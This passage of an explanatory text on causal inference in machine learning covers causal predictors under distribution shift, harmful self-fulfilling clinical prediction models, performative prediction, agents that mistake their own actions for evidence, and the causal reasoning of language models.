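In simulations with eight new cases, the procedure came close to the stable predictor's error for medium shifts. With four cases, it did worse, especially with a long list of candidates. For large shifts, it found the stable predictor even when the list contained every possible set of features. Causal knowledge therefore helped most with medium shifts and very few new cases.

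Kostin and colleagues also tried the procedure on two real systems and report that the results support the theory. One is a light tunnel, a physical device with adjustable sensors and light sources. They trained on three environments and tested on a fourth in which someone had intervened on the device. Their candidates were the sets of features that had been stable in training.

The other system is the activity of ten genes in human cells. Invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features here, probably because many causes are unmeasured. The researchers therefore used all 512 subsets of the nine other genes as candidates, which requires no causal knowledge. Any improvement here is evidence for their way of choosing among predictors, not for using causal features.

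### A test plan

These results suggest the following procedure for someone deciding whether to restrict a predictor to causal features.

1. Name the mechanism that might change, such as a prescribing policy or a measuring device. *OoD Bench* (2022) separates shifts that bring new kinds of input from shifts that change the correlation between features and outcome. The test needs the second kind.
2. Simulate that change at several strengths, from none to a full reversal. Suppose a yes-or-no feature agrees with the outcome in 90% of records. Keeping every record where they disagree and one in nine of the others lowers the agreement to 50%, and keeping one in 81 lowers it to 10%. Selecting records by their outcome can also disturb the relation between the causes and the outcome, so check that this relation has stayed the same.
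3. Find the strength at which the causal predictor overtakes the full one, and compare it with the largest change between past environments.
4. Hold out several whole environments, such as hospitals or years, and fix all settings before looking at them. A single hospital shows the effect of only one shift, however many patients it has.
5. Report each environment separately, along with any groups of patients for whom the unstable feature is likely to mislead.

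The main baseline for a causal predictor is an ordinary model with all the features and the same amount of tuning. The comparison should also include a constant forecast, since nearly half of Nastl and Hardt's causal predictors did little better than that. A third baseline should combine the causal features with effects of the outcome whose mechanisms seem stable. If the new environment provides labelled cases, the causal predictor also has to beat a model trained on those cases alone.

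The results would count against causal features if the full model were at least as accurate as the causal predictor in every held-out environment, and if the causal predictor were more accurate only under changes much larger than any on record. A smaller drop in accuracy isn't enough to favor the causal predictor if it is still less accurate than the full model after the drop.

If the causal predictor has lower error under a plausible but rare shift, the choice of predictor depends on how often that shift occurs. In the skin cancer example, suppose most new clinics have t = 0 and a few have t = 5. The causes alone have a lower average error than the full set only if more than 24% of clinics have the large shift. Adding the stable symptom to the causes lowers this threshold to 6%. A clinic that can't tolerate an occasional large failure might use the restricted set even if large shifts are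 rarer than the threshold.

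## Predictions that guide actions

The shifts in the previous section came from outside the predictor, such as a new clinic or a different measuring device. A predictor can also cause a shift itself. If a hospital uses a risk score to decide whom to admit, the score changes the care patients get, and therefore the outcomes it is supposed to predict. Using the score is an intervention, and its accuracy on past records doesn't show whether using it helps patients.

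### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, a project involving several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. One model, a set of readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, doctors thought this was the probable explanation and added that people with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and so get care earlier.

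The model estimated P(death | asthma) under the care patients used to get. To decide whether to send a patient home, a doctor needs P(death | asthma, do(home)). Suppose 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care and 30% would die at home. A hospital that sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8% would then multiply deaths among its asthma patients by six. Testing the model on other records from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem, because the pattern holds there too. More records wouldn't help much either, since few would describe asthma patients treated at home.

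The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. The researchers still decided against using the networks on patients. They knew several ways to repair the asthma problem, but they couldn't read the networks to check for similar ones. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

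Caruana and colleagues later applied a more readable kind of model to a data set of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression (0.843) and random forests (0.846). Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. An expert can delete the asthma curve or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, but the new curve has to come from medical knowledge because the records can't supply it.

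### Harmful models that stay accurate

If hospitals had sent asthma patients home, many more would have died than the model predicted, and anyone who checked the predictions would have noticed. With other harmful models, checking the predictions doesn't reveal the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that treats all its end-stage patients with radiotherapy and wants to reduce overtreatment. The centre trains a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and decides to treat only patients with a good prognosis, those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps.

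Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, which widens the gap in survival rates between the two groups from 20 to 40 percentage points. The model therefore separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

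Acting on a model's predictions can also make the model look worse. Suppose half of another group of patients have a 10% risk of a heart attack and half have a 30% risk, and none of them takes a preventive drug. A model identifies the high-risk half, and doctors give them the drug, which cuts their risk to 15%. The two halves now have more similar risks, so the model appears to distinguish between them less well.

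| New policy | AUC before | AUC after | What happens to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours | 0.60 | 0.71 | Survival falls from 50% to 40% |
| Preventive drug for the high-risk half | 0.66 | 0.56 | Heart attacks fall from 20% to 12.5% |

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result for a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, doctors used to treat either everyone or no one, and they now treat only the group in which the model predicts the outcome is more likely. If the outcome is desirable and the treatment never makes it less likely in either group, the AUC can't fall after deployment. A rise means harm if doctors used to treat everyone, and benefit if they used to treat no one. The model's accuracy on the old records doesn't affect this.

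They prove a similar result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients to whom it gives a 30% risk go on to have the outcome. In the same setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment can't have changed the outcome in either group, so the new policy must have changed the treatment only where the treatment has no effect.

Such a model can still be useful for treatment decisions, although the paper concludes otherwise. If the cancer centre had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours instead, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have remained calibrated, but those patients would have avoided the side effects.

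Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend testing whether a model helps by giving it to a random selection of caregivers and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They also suggest building models that predict the outcome under each treatment, P(y | do(t), x), from large trials or from records without unmeasured confounding. They criticise American and European regulators for monitoring mostly predictive performance. The paper's evidence consists of proofs and a simulation, in which the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1 while patients did worse. This happened with ordinary effect sizes, but the simulation doesn't show how often it happens in real hospitals. The proofs also don't cover hospitals that treat some patients and not others, as most do.

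A harmful policy can also prevent hospitals from collecting the data that would correct it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule that denies patients a form of ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, if their predicted survival is below 10%. The rule might exclude people with severe lung failure who have had stem-cell transplants. If the technology improved enough to help them, nobody would find out, because none of them would receive it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that some self-fulfilling predictions change only how an outcome comes about, not the outcome itself. For example, a patient who dies after doctors withhold treatment might have died even with it. The death seems to confirm the prediction whether or not treatment could have saved the patient.

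### Performative prediction

A prediction is performative if making it influences the outcome it is about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. Other forecasts help make themselves come true. If a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can make themselves wrong, since drivers may crowd onto a road that is predicted to be empty.

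*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes performative prediction as a distribution shift in response to deployment. In Perdomo and colleagues' 2020 formal framework, D(θ) is the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. In Pearl's notation, this is P(x, y | do(deploy θ)).

Suppose a lender charges higher interest to borrowers it considers risky, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default. In one group of similar borrowers, a predicted default rate of q leads to an actual rate of 0.1 + 0.5q. If the lender predicts 10%, then 15% default. Retraining on the new records raises the prediction to 15%, and the next round raises it to 17.5%. Further rounds move it towards 20%, where the predicted and actual rates match.

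A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would not change it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if an outcome responds continuously to the forecast, there is always a forecast that comes true. Retraining converges to a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the loss function is suitably curved. In the lending example, each round of retraining halves the remaining distance to the stable model.

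A stable forecast may still be a poor choice. The average squared error for individual borrowers is 0.1 + 0.3q, which is 0.16 at the stable point but only 0.10 if the lender predicts that nobody will default. That prediction is false, since 10% still default, but no other prediction has a lower error. The error is lower because cheaper loans lead to fewer defaults, which makes the outcome less uncertain. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Steering helps borrowers in this example, but a company could also use it to push customers towards behaviour that is easy to predict or profitable. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions influence the data, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

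To compare possible forecasts, the lender needs E[Y | x, do(ŷ)], the average outcome for people with features x if they receive the prediction ŷ. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that past records generally don't determine this average. A model usually gives the same prediction to everyone with the same features, so the records don't show how those people would have responded to a different one. Once the lender's forecast has settled at 20%, for example, the records would look the same whether the forecast affected defaults or these borrowers would have defaulted 20% of the time regardless.

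Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect can be determined:

- The predictions contain some randomness.
- The predictions take only a few distinct values. Borrowers just above and just below a cut-off are then nearly identical but receive different predictions.
- The predictions depend on the features in a more complicated way than the outcome itself does.

In each case, the lender must have recorded its predictions. The analysis also assumes that predictions don't change who applies for a loan.

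### A model that copies an expert

Some models act on their own predictions at every step, for example by generating text or controlling a robot. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that such a model can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence about the world.

Suppose one of two boxes contains a prize, and each box is equally likely to be the right one. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is picks the right box 90% of the time. (In the original example, the demonstrator is always right.) A model trains on records of the demonstrator's picks and what was in the boxes. It works well as a predictor. When it sees the demonstrator pick box 1, it calculates

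P(prize in box 1 | pick box 1) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Now the model has to pick a box itself, without knowing where the prize is. The demonstrator picked each box half the time, so the model picks at random. Say it picks box 1. If it treats this pick like one of the demonstrator's, it again gives the prize a 0.9 probability of being there. But a random pick carries no information about the prize. Treating the pick as an intervention removes the arrow from the prize's location to the pick, and the probability stays where it was:

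P(prize in box 1 | do(pick box 1)) = 0.5

The mistake grows with repetition. Suppose the model has to name a box twice before anyone opens one, and the demonstrator's errors are independent. After picking box 1, the model picks it again with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If it does, the probability it assigns to the prize being in box 1 rises to 0.81/0.82, or about 99%, although it has received no new information.

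If a model treats its own actions as evidence, feedback from the world may not be enough to correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with five arms, where the best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model treats its own pull of arm 3 as the expert's, the odds that arm 3 is the best, against any other arm, rise sixfold. Losing cuts those odds to a third, so pulling arm 3 and losing still doubles them. In three runs of 20 rounds, a model that conditioned on its own actions settled on the wrong arm twice. In three runs where it treated them as interventions, it tried more arms and ended up mostly pulling the best one.

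The same argument applies to language models. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers usually know the menu, so in the training data that statement is evidence that cheeseburgers are available. The statement isn't evidence if the model generated it, but the model's later predictions depend on it just as they would if a user had written it.

One remedy is to update on observations as usual but ignore the model's own actions as evidence. In the gambling example, this removes the factor of six and keeps the information from the payouts. The calculation requires an explicit causal model that includes the hidden variable, which an ordinary sequence model doesn't provide. Ortega and colleagues therefore propose a way to train a network so that it behaves as if it had done the calculation. They call it counterfactual teaching:

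1. The network chooses an action, and the interaction continues from that action.
2. An expert who knows the hidden variable reveals what they would have done at the same point.
3. Training increases the probability that the network gives to the expert's action.

During this training, the network's own choices carry no information about the hidden variable, so it learns not to treat them as evidence. The expert has to be available throughout, because recorded demonstrations are generally not enough, even in unlimited numbers. If the network picks box 2 and the record shows box 1, the record doesn't show what the expert would have done after box 2. Another record that starts with box 2 may come from a game with the prize in a different place. The problem largely disappears when observations quickly reveal the hidden variable, for instance if the boxes are transparent.

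Recorded actions can also mislead a system about which actions work. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in systems that learn to choose actions that bring a reward. If a hidden cause influenced both the recorded action and the reward, the average reward after that action is as misleading as the raw recovery rates at the hospital.

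### Learning to experiment from records

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem shows that observational data alone almost never determine the effects of interventions. Pearl concluded that machine-learning systems that only optimise some property of observed data can't reason about actions or experiments. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data can include the results of interventions. Scientific papers, for example, report experiments, and a system that reads enough of them might learn how to run experiments of its own.

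They tested this with five variables whose causal graph changed in every episode. An expert first set each variable in turn to see what happened to the others. The expert then received a goal, such as making variable E as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. A network learned to imitate recordings of the expert and never acted during training.

In the training graphs, variable D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test graphs, E depended mainly on D or on a path through D. The network now ran its own experiments, found the new connection and used it to earn close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than four simpler rules did. Two of these relied on correlations, one repeated the intervention that had produced the highest value, and one was based on the intervention that had produced the largest change.

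In another test, only five of ten variables mattered in each episode, and a cue showed which ones. The network learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations absent from training.

These results don't contradict the theorem. The network couldn't infer the new graph from its training data, and in a further test it had to intervene because observation alone was not enough. It learned from the recordings a method for working out new graphs.

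The results also fit the two-box example. The demonstrator there knew something that the records didn't show, while the expert in these experiments started out ignorant and learned everything through recorded interventions. A network that copies such an expert has access to all the reasons for the expert's choices. Records of human behaviour often leave out the reasons behind it, so the method may work less well on them. Lampinen and colleagues also note that their graphs were small and had no cycles, and that learning through action is often more effective.

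### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model.

The proof reconstructs the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose an agent scores a point for correctly predicting whether a randomly chosen patient at the hospital will recover. The experimenter treats every patient, forces the outcome to "not recovered" in a share p of cases, and tells the agent about both changes. The recovery rate is (1 − p) × 0.675, so the best answer changes from yes to no when p passes 26%. If the experimenter treats nobody, the rate is (1 − p) × 0.55 and the best answer changes at 9%. Anyone who observes these switching points can calculate P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.675 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.55.

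An agent that had learned only the conditional rates (57% for treated patients and 70% for untreated ones) would switch at 12% and 29%. It would give the worse answer whenever p fell between its switching point and the correct one.

The theorem extends this idea to whole graphs. From the optimal decisions under every change considered, one can recover the causal graph and the joint distribution of all the variables that affect the agent's score, including those the agent can't observe. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible score, the recovered probabilities have errors roughly proportional to the shortfall, and the graph may be missing arrows that represent weak effects. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to make good decisions under these changes.

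The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The agent's decision affects its score but not the environment. This covers classification and forecasting, but not an agent that changes the world it is acting in.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment's variables.
- The agent performs well under every mixture of "local" interventions. These either set a variable to a fixed value or transform its value without reference to other variables.
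- The environment's variables include all their common causes, and the scoring rule is known.
- The environment isn't one of a negligible set of exceptions, such as one in which a variable changes how much the score varies but never its average.

The agent is told which change has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because an agent that can cope without being told could also cope if it were told.

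Richens and Everitt show that the agent has "learned" a causal model in the narrow sense that its decisions contain the same information as one. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent stores a graph, that its causal knowledge is easy to find inside a neural network, or that ordinary training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't determine the causal model, no method can guarantee good decisions under all these changes. For example, to handle any change in either a disease or its symptom, an agent needs data or assumptions that settle which one causes the other.

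The main limit on what the theorem implies in practice is that it requires agents to cope with a wide range of changes. Nastl and Hardt's predictors did well in new environments without a list of causes, but those environments covered only a small part of that range. A model can pass many realistic tests and still contain little causal information. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer changes to reveal a less complete causal model.

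They also expect the result to extend to agents that change their environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a related result for agents that pursue goals, and gives an algorithm for recovering a model of the environment from such an agent. Whether an agent needs a model depends on the task. An agent that only has to optimize the next step doesn't need to learn how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another. The paper suggests that there may be a hierarchy of agents, similar to Pearl's causal hierarchy, in which different abilities require different amounts of causal knowledge.

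### Language models and interventional questions

A language model may answer a causal question correctly because its training text contains the answer. Richens and Everitt noted in 2024 that language models had achieved the best scores on some causal reasoning benchmarks, but that researchers disagreed about whether the models were reasoning about causes.

Lampinen and colleagues tried to separate the two by testing whether a model could apply an experimental strategy to a new case. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text. In each task, an object's colour, shape or texture determined the reward, but the model was not told which. It could change one feature of an object to make it unique, see whether choosing that object brought a reward, and use the results to make a final choice. The prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three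 features ever determined the reward, and the test used the third.

Chinchilla could solve these new cases only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples for good performance on the two familiar features, and the model chose from a short list of options at each step. The test therefore shows that, with careful prompting, a model trained only on text can extend an experimental strategy. It doesn't measure how well the model would design an experiment without help. A result for a model from 2023 or earlier is also a poor guide to what current models can do.

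Applying an experimental strategy is also different from calculating an effect from existing data. DoVerifier, described earlier, tests part of the ability to do such calculations. A fuller test could give a model the hospital's table with invented names for the variables, so that it can't rely on medical knowledge, and ask for the effect of X on Y under two graphs. The right answer is an increase of 12.5 percentage points if Z is a common cause of X and Y, and a decrease of 13 points if Z is an effect of X. A model that ignores the graph would give the same answer both times and get at least one wrong.
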